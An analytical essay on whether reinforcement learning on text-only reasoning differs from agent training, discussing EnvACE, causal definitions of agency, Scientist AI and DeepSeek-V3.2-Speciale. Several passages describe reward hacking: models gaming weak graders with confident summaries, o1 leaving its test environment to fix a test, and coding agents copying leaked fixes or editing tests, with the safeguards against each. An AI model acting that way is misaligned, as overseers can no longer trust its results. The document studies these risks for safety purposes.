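| Case | Any tool | More than one exchange | Outside information | Lasting change | Long horizon | Reward for a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
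| Text-only maths | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Maths with a Python sandbox | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the interpreter | Rarely | No |
| Proof search with a proof checker | Yes | Yes | No | No | Often | No |
| Search over a frozen corpus | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless memorised | No | Rarely | No |
| Live browsing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Often | No |
| Repairing a software repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the reset | Yes | Yes |
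| Text-only dialogue with a simulated user | No | Yes | Yes | Only in the simulated user | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| EnvACE | No working tool | Only with itself | No | No | Sometimes, if imagined calls count | No outside state exists |

### Where the criteria go wrong

The tool criterion groups ToRL's maths model, which by default could run Python once per problem, with an agent that makes hundreds of calls to repair a large program. Zhipu AI departed from this criterion by putting tool-assisted maths in GLM-5's reasoning stage. The criterion also leaves out dialogue without tools, even though a model that spends twenty messages finding out what a simulated traveller wants is doing what people expect of an agent.

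If an episode counts as agent training only when the model actually calls the tool, the label can change between attempts at the same question. At the start of ToRL's training, only about 40% of answers contained code.

Counting exchanges includes dialogue, but the count can mislead because it depends on how the conversation is formatted. In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) trained research agents to use web search, a page reader and Python. They found that Qwen3 and QwQ models worked better when each step looked like a new question. The system put the original question, the earlier tool calls and their results into one user message, left out the model's earlier reasoning, and asked for the next action. A third model, gpt-oss, kept the usual multi-turn format. Anyone counting turns in the prompt would call the first two models' training single-turn and the third's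 multi-turn, although all three searched the web repeatedly and received one reward at the end.

Even a correct count classifies proof search as agent training, because the model receives the proof checker's error messages and tries again, though most people would still call it mathematical reasoning.

The outside-information criterion comes closest to ordinary usage. Under it, both maths cases count as reasoning, because a Python program's output follows from the program and a proof checker's verdict follows from the rules of logic. Browsing, software repair and dialogue count as agent tasks, because the model cannot deduce what a web page or an unseen file contains, or what a traveller's budget is.

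This criterion gives the wrong answer when information the model would normally get by using tools is put in the prompt instead. Suppose a developer pastes an entire repository into the prompt, along with its tests and the software it depends on. The model could then in principle work out the contents of every file and the result of every test, so the criterion would classify the same repair as reasoning training. But the model would still open files, edit them and run tests, and most engineers would still call it a coding agent.

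A threshold based on length would put tasks that use the same tools into different categories. Nguyen and colleagues report that an agent built on o4-mini needed up to 50 tool calls for some of their training questions. The threshold would separate these from a simpler question that takes two searches, which would count as reasoning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest measuring a task's length by the effort a person would need. Needless steps would not make a task count as longer, but a hard proof can take a mathematician weeks, so text-only maths could count as a longer task than booking a flight.

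The last criterion, reward for a state of the world, fits software repair, where the scorer runs tests on the files the model has changed. It excludes most browsing agents, including those of Nguyen and colleagues, which earned their reward for an answer or a report. It also depends on how the developer has the model submit its work. A model can repair a program by editing files in a sandbox or by writing out the changes as its final answer. The scorer can apply the written changes to a fresh copy of the program, so the same tests can reward either a state or an answer.

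### Reading from the world and changing it

Zhang and colleagues distinguish ordinary text, which does not change the outside world, from structured actions, which either acquire information or modify the environment. Looking up a train and cancelling a ticket therefore both count as structured actions in their definition of agent training.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates these two actions by dividing an agent's situation into an epistemic state, which is everything in its context, and a world state, which is everything its actions have changed outside that context. Fetching a page changes only the epistemic state, and the software running the agent can always undo that change by deleting text from the context. Actions that change the world state differ in how fully anyone can undo them.

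| Action | Changes the outside world? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file or fetch a web page | No | There is nothing to undo |
| Edit a file that has a saved copy | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| Book a hotel room | Yes | Partly: the agent can cancel, but the hotel may charge a fee |
| Send an email | Yes | No |

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) gives a stricter test for the second row. An effect is reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself. Deleting a file from remote storage that the software does not control fails the test, even if the storage company keeps a backup.

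Developers already use the distinction. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites the labels for read-only and destructive tools in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The distinction also affects what an agent has to learn. Nguyen and colleagues contrast their research agents, which can call tools in a flexible order, with email and computer-use agents, whose steps are largely irreversible. An email agent can't take back a message sent to the wrong person, while opening the wrong page only wastes a research agent's call.

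But using this distinction to separate reasoning training from agent training gives an odd result. Search agents mostly read, so training them would count as reasoning training, and OpenAI's deep research would hardly qualify as an agent.

Reading a web page can also do harm in the outside world, because the page's address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. OpenAI stopped deep research from opening addresses that the system had made up for this reason. Whether fetching a page "changes nothing" depends on whether the site's records count as part of the world.

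#### Sandboxes that the developer wipes

Software repair clearly changes something outside the model. If the model deletes a function, the function is missing the next time it runs the tests. But developers normally discard the sandbox when the episode ends. They have a strong reason to do this when training with GRPO, because all the attempts it compares have to start from the same files. If the first attempt fixed the bug and the system kept the fix, the second attempt would have nothing to repair.

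If a change must survive the episode to count as lasting, almost no software repair in training qualifies, because the environment is reset afterward, which removes every edit. The criterion would therefore exclude software repair, the task that people most readily call agent training.

The criterion counts too much as agent training if a change to outside state only has to last until the model's next action. CoRT's interpreter lets a model solving an equation store a number in one program and use it in the next, which is such a change. The interpreter that Nguyen and colleagues used starts afresh each time, so no variables carry over. Training on the same maths problem would count as agent training with CoRT's interpreter and as reasoning training with theirs.

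A more sensible version of the criterion is based on what the action would do in normal use. Editing a repository would then count, since a deployed coding agent's edits stay, while storing a number in a notebook would not. This gives reasonable answers for most cases, but it makes the label depend on how the finished model is meant to be used. If two laboratories ran identical training, one to build a product and the other to study bug-fixing in sandboxes, only the first would have done agent training.

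### EnvACE: a model that plays its own environment

EnvACE is the hardest case because its training looks like agent training in every respect except that there is no environment. Xu and colleagues gave one model two roles. In the acting role, it writes a tool call. In the rehearsal role, it writes the reply the tool would give, then returns to the acting role and continues from that reply. An episode can run for 30 turns without any outside program executing a call. At the end, either a program that checks the outcome or a separate language model with a checklist scores the attempt.

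The model wrote the tool's reply, so training includes the reply in the update instead of masking it. The environment's term in the general formula now depends on the weights, so it no longer drops out.

The update uses a separate average for each role. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a task. Two succeed after two tool calls each, and two fail after four calls each. A successful attempt contains three acting outputs (two calls and an answer) and two rehearsed replies, while a failed attempt contains five acting outputs and four rehearsed replies.

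- The average reward over acting outputs is 6/16 = 0.375, so each one in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.625.
- The average over rehearsed replies is 4/12 = 0.333, so each one in a successful attempt gets +0.667.

The model is rewarded for succeeding at the task, so a convenient invented reply, such as "refund approved", could in principle earn as much as an accurate one. Results on tests with outside environments suggest that this did not spoil the training of the largest model. On τ²-Bench, where the model helps simulated customers, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 36.7%, compared with 31.2% after standard GRPO. The gains were less consistent at smaller sizes. The 4-billion-parameter version improved only slightly on τ²-Bench, from 27.9% to 28.5%, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 37.3% to 29.6%.

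Xu and colleagues call the method agentic RL, and its purpose and results support the name. Yet during training no tool runs, no outside party replies and nothing outside the model changes. By the outside-information criterion, this is pure reasoning training, because each episode consists only of a prompt and the model's own text. The published rehearsal prompt has a space for earlier tool calls and their true results, but that prompt is for using the finished model. Even if training filled the same space, the results would be part of the prompt, like the information given in a maths problem.

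The exchange criterion can give different labels to two similar ways of training. The researchers also trained a version with separate models for acting and for playing the environment. Because the acting model received replies from outside itself, its training had several exchanges and counts as agent training. The version with shared weights counts as reasoning training, though both learned from the same kind of episode. The version with separate models scored 35.5% on τ²-Bench, 1.2 points below the one with shared weights.

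The finished model can also simulate an action in its reasoning before taking it. In one example, a user asked to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The model simulated the update, predicted that it would fail, and looked up the reservation instead. It had learned to choose a safe lookup over an invalid change without practising either on a real booking system.

### The causal definition of an agent

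Every criterion so far describes the training episode. Another approach is to define an agent and then check whether the training involves one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost.

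In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares and chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time.

- Going right finds the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 70%.
- Going left finds it with probability (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 30%.

If researchers move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this and wants the cheese will switch sides. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it did not choose. Kenton and colleagues also check that the mouse is responding to the effects of its own choice. When its choice no longer affects where it ends up, moving the cheese should no longer change its choice.

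#### A text-only model with and without its training

Kenton and colleagues found that many machines count as agents only if the process that created them is included in the system. A finished thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. They apply the same reasoning to RL, where the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally is not, because its weights no longer change.

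Suppose a text-only model learns to count the primes below 1,000, of which there are 168. If the grader instead rewarded numbers one higher than the correct ones throughout training, the update would reinforce the model's occasional mistaken answers of 169, and the model would drift towards that number. The example also passes the extra check, because GRPO does not push the model towards any particular answer when every answer earns the same score. The model and its training together therefore meet the definition without a tool or a second exchange.

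If the weights stay fixed and nobody tells the model about the new grader, it keeps answering 168, so by the paper's reasoning it is not an agent. The same applies to a frozen software agent whose tests have secretly changed. The definition therefore doesn't separate reasoning RL from agent RL, because both produce agents if training is counted, and generally neither does if it is left out.

Frozen policies are harder to judge when they are language models, because they can respond to changes described to them. Kenton and colleagues say humans pass the test easily, partly because a person can learn about changed consequences through ordinary language. A frozen language model can do this too. If the prompt explains that the grader rewards one more than the true count, a capable model can answer 169 with no change to its weights.

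| System | How it learns about the changed grader | Does its answer change? | Is it an agent under the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model with its training | Through rewards | Yes, after enough updates | Yes |
| Frozen text-only model | It does not | No | No |
| Frozen text-only model, told in the prompt | Through the prompt | It can | Depends on what counts as its policy |

The last row is ambiguous because a frozen model gives new answers to new prompts but always follows the same fixed rule for turning prompts into text. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about policies in general. An observer can call a policy adaptive because its output varies with its input, or non-adaptive because the same input always leads to the same choice of action.

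In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey wrote that the definition works well when a model's variables divide neatly into the events in one episode and the mechanisms that govern those events in every episode. A sentence in a prompt about how the grader works belongs to both groups, because it is an event in the episode and also describes a mechanism.

Tools let a frozen model detect changes that nobody has told it about. If a command that used to copy files now deletes the originals, a coding agent can notice the missing files and change its approach, whereas a text-only model has to rely on its prompt for that information. This gives some support to drawing the line at whether a model receives replies from outside, but that depends on what the finished model is connected to, and the developer can add those connections after training.

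A rival formal account leaves out how the machine was created. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden world. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing that world, so a text-only model would not fail such a test merely because it has no tools.

### The case for a sharp line

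Zhang and colleagues draw the best-known version of the sharp line, between their one-step problem and their POMDP. The most persuasive version depends on whether the model receives outside information in response to its own actions, regardless of the number of steps. A coding agent has to decide which file to open before it knows what the file contains, and text-only maths gives no practice at that. This rule fits the common labels for most of the eight cases. A few borderline cases do not refute it, because a distinction can hold even when some cases fall between the two categories.

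EnvACE is a more serious problem than a borderline case. It can consistently be called reasoning training that happens to produce a better agent, but the label would then describe only where the training text came from, not whether the training was meant to teach a model to act or whether it succeeded.

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by RL are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not, because RL systems learn to exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs, whereas supervised systems learn only to give better outputs to individual inputs. Classifying systems by training method would separate R1-Zero from a model that imitates worked solutions, but it is less clear whether Butlin's reason for the distinction applies to R1-Zero. If each token counts as an output, it becomes part of the model's next input, and the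 model can exploit that effect. If the whole response is a single output, there is no later input to exploit.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently as the essential property of an agent. EnvACE trains a very similar ability, since the model predicts a tool's reply and can use the prediction to choose another action. By this criterion, a model trained without any environment could be a clearer example of an agent than one that learned by trial and error on a live website.

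### Degrees of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four characteristics that tend to increase it:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person in between.
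- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine has to write the queries, choose the papers and compile the notes. WebGPT could do some of this from a topic alone, so on this task it was more of an agent than the search engine.

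R1-Zero's maths training scores highly on two of the four characteristics, because the prompt gives the problem without a method and the model is trained to maximise a numerical reward. It arguably involves long-term planning too, since later steps of a proof depend on earlier ones. Only its directness of impact is clearly low. These mixed scores explain why people can disagree about whether a text-only reasoning model is an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four characteristics and contrasts agents with chatbots mainly on directness, since an agent can do harm itself, while a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output.

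Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, each with numbered levels, mostly from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the ability to affect an environment. Goal complexity is how involved the system's goals are, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
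| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles do not form a single ranking. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 because it learned partly through RL and makes a long series of moves. It has less efficacy because its moves affect only a Go board, whereas people may act on a chatbot's advice.

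The strongest feature of this approach is that it explains how training and tools each contribute to agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that advanced reasoning may greatly increase autonomy and goal complexity, while release into the real world can sharply increase efficacy. Reasoning training could therefore make a model more of an agent without giving it any tools. Reasoning and agent training would differ in which dimensions they raise and by how much, and a training run that mixed them would need no special category.

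The scales are less useful for labelling a training run. Efficacy depends on how much control a system has and whether its environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. A coding agent with substantial control of a sandbox that resets would get level 2, the same as ChatGPT-3.5 in a chat window. Connecting the same agent to a company's live database would raise its efficacy without any further training. That database is also hard to place on the scale, because the agent changes it without a person in between but handles no physical object.

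The approach still has some thresholds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not count something as an agent if it has no goal or cannot influence an environment, yet their lowest level of efficacy describes an "AI agent" that can only observe.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn Kenton and colleagues' causal definition into a matter of degree. A system needs to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They say language models can adapt through context, as a frozen model does when a prompt describes a new grader. They rank self-driving cars above language models at representing how actions relate to outcomes, because the cars model the effects of their steering and braking, while a language model has only learned correlations between prompts and responses. EnvACE's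 rehearsals weaken the case for that ranking, at least for models that have practised predicting what their tool calls would return.

Choosing different dimensions can also change the result. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collected the attributes of agentic AI from 21 works, and its list includes coordination with other agents, which is in neither set of four above. A laboratory using that list could rate a team of simple programs above a single model that repairs software.

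### The case against any useful line

Abel and colleagues give the best reason to stop looking for a criterion, although they don't draw that conclusion themselves. They argue that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a *reference frame*, which includes a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables, a test for meaningful goals, and a rule for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They regard each choice as arbitrary, in the sense that the system itself does not determine it.

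The boundary between agent and environment is hard to place even in simple cases. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The Python interpreter in ReTool is similar. If the boundary encloses only the model, the model exchanges messages with an environment, but if it also encloses the interpreter, the larger system solves a maths problem without outside help. In EnvACE, a boundary around the acting role makes the rehearsal role its environment, while a boundary around the weights leaves no environment.

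Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this for their own definition. Which parts of a system count as decisions depends on the variables the researcher includes, and a coarse description may hide an agent that a more detailed one would reveal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) tries to reduce the dependence on definitions by looking at how a system processes information. It requires that the way an agent transforms its inputs can adapt over time. The same question remains for a frozen language model, whose behaviour changes with its context although its weights do not.

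A measurement that depends on a frame of reference can still be useful if people agree on the frame. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and speed limits work because everyone uses the ground. Similarly, an engineer planning a training cluster can sort tasks by how long their episodes last, while a researcher studying whether a model learns to seek out facts can sort the same tasks by whether they involve outside information and get a different division.

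Anyone claiming that no line is useful would have to show that these labels predict nothing worth knowing about the trained model. The two versions of EnvACE are slight evidence for that view, because the exchange criterion separates them but their scores differ by only 1.2 points. However, they differ only in where the imagined environment sits. Comparing a model trained on real repositories with one trained only on text-only maths would be a much fairer test of whether the label matters.

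## Do safety arguments about non-agentic reasoning models survive?

The difference between reasoning training and agent training matters most for one argument about safety. Many researchers worry more about AI systems that pursue goals in the world than about systems that only answer questions. If the two kinds of training are separate, a developer might get strong reasoning without the risks of agents. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

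1. RL on text-only reasoning problems does not turn a model into an agent.
2. This training is enough to match the best reasoning that any model can do.
3. Developers can therefore have the strongest reasoning without building agents.

Both premises have to hold for the same model. R1-Zero fits the first premise well, because DeepSeek trained it only on text and scored only its answers and their format, but current models reason far better. GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the frontier, but OpenAI penalised it for unauthorised actions, which indicates that it was also trained in environments.

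### The older debate about tools and agents

The argument is older than reasoning models. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a charity that worked on AI risk for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

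This proposal depends on whether programmers can separate the calculation from the action. Tool-integrated reasoning mixes them, since a model may run a program or search the web while working out its answer. Karnofsky did allow for a tool that takes a fixed set of simple, safe actions to collect data, such as querying a search engine, and requests human approval for anything else. A maths model with an isolated Python interpreter might still count as a tool on those terms, but a model with unrestricted command-line access would not.

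The writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be both more economical and more intelligent than tools. The economic argument is that people slow things down. If a person accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed, so a firm gains a lot by removing the person.

The argument about intelligence is that acting helps a system think, because it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult outside software. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, since it can always decline to act, and can do better whenever acting helps.

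The proof assumes that the agent has had enough training to learn when acting does not help. Real training is limited, and Intern-S2-Preview's developers trained separate experts because they expected reasoning and agent tasks to interfere with each other. The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but does not establish how large the gap between them is. A slightly weaker tool could still be worth having if it were much safer.

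Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choices about which parts of its input to process and how much computation to do. By that standard, R1-Zero became more of an agent when RL trained it to think longer. That makes premise one false almost by definition, but it matters little for safety, because thinking longer changes nothing outside the model.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) revived the idea of a powerful system that does not act. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the actions open to a system. A conscious, completely paralysed person may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be very intelligent, with as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible. It would explain data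 and estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could also check the actions that other AI agents propose and block those likely to cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI proposal shares the argument's conclusion, but it does not use RL on maths problems to produce strong reasoning. Their reasons for avoiding RL also cast doubt on premise one.

### Does training on text alone produce goals?

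Text-only RL can make a model more intelligent in this sense, and it gives the model no new affordances. The dispute is about goal-directedness.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work at LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, they define goal-directedness as a capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that brings them about. One of their examples is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. It only reports what the data support when trained in the standard way, but it has a preference if its developers give one category double weight.

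Suppose an event happens in 30% of cases that look alike. The standard classifier learns to give it a probability of 30%. If training doubles the weight on the cases where the event happens, the probability that minimises the loss rises to 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3), or about 46%. The classifier then overstates the event's chances, although it has no way to make the event happen.

An outcome reward also moves a model away from plain prediction. Suppose that, given a model's working, the answer to a problem has a 60% chance of being 168 and a 40% chance of being 167. A good predictor assigns those probabilities to the two answers. If the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it averages 0.60 by always answering 168, but only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 by answering 168 60% of the time and 167 40% of the time. RL therefore trains it to commit to the answer most likely to be rewarded.

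That is a kind of preference, but a narrow one. The stored answer is fixed before the episode begins, so the model cannot make 167 correct by arguing for it. Training a model to please people is different, because what people think of an answer depends partly on how the model presents it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes sycophancy and unintended goals to this sort of training. DeepSeek gave R1 some of this training, using learned reward models to score its helpfulness, but gave R1-Zero none.

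#### Gaming a grader in text

A text-only model can still learn to exploit a weak grader. DeepSeek did not use trained models as graders in R1's reasoning training because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders during long training runs.

Suppose a model writes eight flawed proofs of a theorem, and the judge accepts the two that end with a confident summary. GRPO gives those two a positive advantage, so the update makes confident summaries more likely. After many such updates, the model may write one for every proof, valid or not.

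The model may end its proofs with a confident summary out of bad habit, having learned that this is how proofs end. Or it may have learned to work out what the judge wants and supply it, which is closer to pursuing a goal. Either would raise the reward in training, so a rising reward doesn't show which one the model learned. A researcher could tell the model that a new judge rejects proofs with confident summaries. The model should keep writing them if it has the habit, and stop if it is aiming for the judge's approval. This experiment resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, which looks at whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects.

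*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs become more driven, and more like agents, as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 leaving its test environment to repair a broken test. Whether this counts against premise one depends on which version of o1 was involved. OpenAI had trained the final o1 to run code, so that training could explain the behaviour. If the model was o1-preview, which had no such training, the case would suggest that reasoning training can prepare a model to pursue a goal by unexpected means as soon as it has tools.

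#### Is one answer too short for agency?

A defender of premise one can accept that text-only models game their graders and still deny that the models are agents. Everything a model does to earn the reward happens inside one answer. The next episode starts from a new prompt, and the model has no memory of the previous one. Training never rewards it for a plan that continues across episodes.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in its formal case for Scientist AI. It considers harms that a single ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause. To cause one, the system would have to make very large errors about safety, or many smaller ones that fit together across different questions and users. The system also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder.

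However, a model's errors can form a consistent pattern across conversations even if it has no memory, because every copy has the same weights. If training has taught the model to reassure whoever checks its work, it will do so in a million separate conversations without remembering or coordinating. The risk depends on how likely training is to produce such a pattern.

The 2026 paper answers this with a bound:

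P(training produces a dangerous system) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The proof takes the systems that exist before training, when their weights are random, and groups them by how well they fit the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability that the trained system is dangerous is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the bound is 1, so it gives no guarantee.

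The argument that *C* is small depends on a rule that Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*. Training must never select a system because of what happens when people use its outputs. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between two saved versions based on which did better after release. Without that signal, nothing in training directly favours the rare dangerous systems.

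Text-only maths training partly follows this rule. The stored answers are fixed, and the reward does not depend on anything that happens after the model is released. But the model learns from its own attempts, and each reasoning step earns credit according to what it leads to. When the grader is another model, the reward also depends on how the answer affects that grader. Training can then select directly for outputs that mislead the grader, so the reason for expecting a small *C* no longer applies.

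The Scientist AI proposal also offers little reassurance about a reasoning model like R1-Zero. The design has a *generator*, which proposes hypotheses and arguments much as a reasoning model does in its trace, and an *estimator*, which judges how likely each statement is to be true. Fornasiere and colleagues require only the estimator to be neutral. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator is there to catch them. R1-Zero on its own is closer to a generator with no estimator.

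The proposal also does not yet show that a strong reasoner without goals exists. The 2026 paper lists requirements for its data processing, such as separating facts from people's claims, but gives no finished method for meeting them. It argues that dangerous systems are rare but does not measure how rare. LawZero was still building the system in March 2026.

The first premise survives in a weaker form. Text-only RL on problems with fixed answers gives a model no practice at acting on the world and little training pressure toward goals beyond the current answer. It can still teach the model to exploit its grader, and researchers do not know how that behavior would carry over if someone later gave the model tools.

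### Is text-only training enough for frontier reasoning?

The best public test of premise two is DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the experimental version of V3.2 that DeepSeek released in December 2025. During RL, DeepSeek trained the model only on reasoning data and penalized length less than it had for V3.2. It also added data and a reward method from an earlier project on mathematical proofs.

Speciale reached gold-medal level in four of the hardest competitions of 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that the model had no tools or internet access in any of them.

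| Competition in 2025 | Speciale's result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42 points: five problems solved in full, none for the sixth |
| China Mathematical Olympiad | 102 of 126 points |
| International Olympiad in Informatics | 492 of 600 points, equivalent to 10th place |
| ICPC World Finals (university programming) | 10 of 12 problems, equivalent to 2nd place |

The model did have help from the software around it. For each informatics problem, it wrote 500 candidate programs. DeepSeek ran them on the problem's sample tests, discarded those that failed, and used another model to remove attempts in which Speciale wrote that it could not solve the problem. The rules allow at most 50 submissions per problem, so DeepSeek submitted the 50 remaining programs with the longest reasoning traces. For the university contest, DeepSeek used the same method with 32 candidates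 per problem. On the proofs, the model graded and revised its own work until it gave the work full marks or reached a limit on revisions.

None of this gave the model a tool. Code ran in the programming contests, but the published method does not return the results to the model, just as R1 never received the results of its hidden tests. In the mathematics contests, the model reread only its own text. The scores therefore support a claim about reasoning without tools, but they were achieved by the model together with a system that selected among its attempts. The model would probably have scored lower with a single attempt per problem.

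#### Speciale and V3.2 compared

V3.2 went through RL on agent tasks as well as reasoning, so the two models offer a rough comparison.

| Test without tools | V3.2 | Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, with 16,000 tokens per answer | 96.0%, with 23,000 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5%, with 19,000 | 99.2%, with 27,000 |
| Codeforces rating | 2386, with 42,000 | 2701, with 77,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1%, with 21,000 | 30.6%, with 35,000 |

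Speciale reasoned well without agent tasks in its RL training. This does not show that agent tasks held V3.2 back, because Speciale also wrote between 40% and 85% more text per answer, while DeepSeek had deliberately kept V3.2's answers short to save money. DeepSeek also reported that V3.2 improved without the length limit.

The result changes on Humanity's Last Exam when V3.2 is given a search engine. It scored 40.8%, 10 points more than Speciale scored without one. Many of the exam's questions depend on an obscure fact that a model may never have learned. Premise two is therefore much stronger for mathematics, where the question usually contains everything needed to answer it, than for reasoning that depends on outside evidence.

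#### What Speciale had seen before

If Speciale's earlier training included agent tasks, Speciale does not show that text-only training is enough. *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not identify the checkpoint (saved version of the model) from which Speciale's RL began. DeepSeek writes that it trained Speciale "exclusively on reasoning data", which could describe all training after pre-training or only the RL.

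| Possible starting point | Agent training it would have had |
|---|---|
| V3.2's base model | None after pre-training |
| The base model after supervised training on the specialists' outputs | Imitation of agents' attempts at search, coding and general tasks |
| The finished V3.2 | The same imitation, followed by RL on agent tasks |

The first starting point fits DeepSeek's wording best. DeepSeek trained each of V3.2's specialists from the base model, and it could have trained Speciale the same way. If it used the second starting point instead, Speciale would have learned from thousands of examples of tool use before its reasoning RL began.

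Even a base model may have been trained on examples of agents' behaviour. Yandex put tool-use trajectories into the last pre-training stage of its own base model, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not say whether DeepSeek's pre-training data contained any. Bengio and colleagues raise a more general concern, that a model trained to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives. Speciale is good evidence that a model can reach olympiad gold without an RL stage on agent tasks, but weaker evidence that it can do so without any training on agents' behaviour.

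According to DeepSeek's release note, also titled *DeepSeek-V3.2*, developers could use Speciale through a temporary service with no tool calls until 15 December 2025. This does not settle the matter, because a company can switch off tool calls for a model that can make them. OpenAI similarly withheld built-in tools at first from developers who used o3.

#### Beyond the olympiads

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond Olympiad gold by proving results that mathematicians had left open, so premise two now has to cover research as well as competitions.

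A reader cannot tell from a finished proof how the model found it. The model may have called a proof checker hundreds of times, or it may have written the same proof entirely in text and had it checked afterwards.

If a model had trained with tools, even a proof it found without using them would be limited evidence of what a model trained without tools could do. Similarly, o3's scores without Python do not show how o3 would have performed if it had been trained only on text.

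Tools also matter more in research than in an olympiad. Olympiad problems have known solutions that can be worked out in a few hours, whereas a researcher may need to search the literature or test a conjecture on millions of cases, far too many for a model to write out in tokens. Speciale's medals make premise two plausible for hard, self-contained problems, but they do not establish it for research mathematics.

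### What tools add to the risk

#### Reaching the grader

A text-only model can influence its grader only through its answer, but a model that works in a software environment may have other ways to influence it. *Intern-S2-Preview* lists leaked solutions and altered tests among the ways a model can cheat to earn reward in such environments.

Suppose a model has to fix a bug that a project's programmers fixed years ago. The model could copy their solution if the project's version history contains it, or edit the failing test so that it always passes. Shanghai AI Laboratory designed its training system to block both.

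| Way to earn a reward without fixing the bug | In a text-only episode | Safeguard for Intern-S2-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the known fix | Only from memory | Reduce the project's history to one starting version and remove links to the original |
| Read the hidden tests | Impossible | Keep the tests and the correct fix outside the model's workspace until it has finished |
| Change the tests | Impossible | Restore the original test files after the model stops |
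| Make one test pass by breaking something else | Possible | Require the tests of existing features to pass too |

The laboratory also removes task names that would identify the original bug report. It records faults in the testing system separately from the model's failures, so it does not mistake a crash for the model's behaviour.

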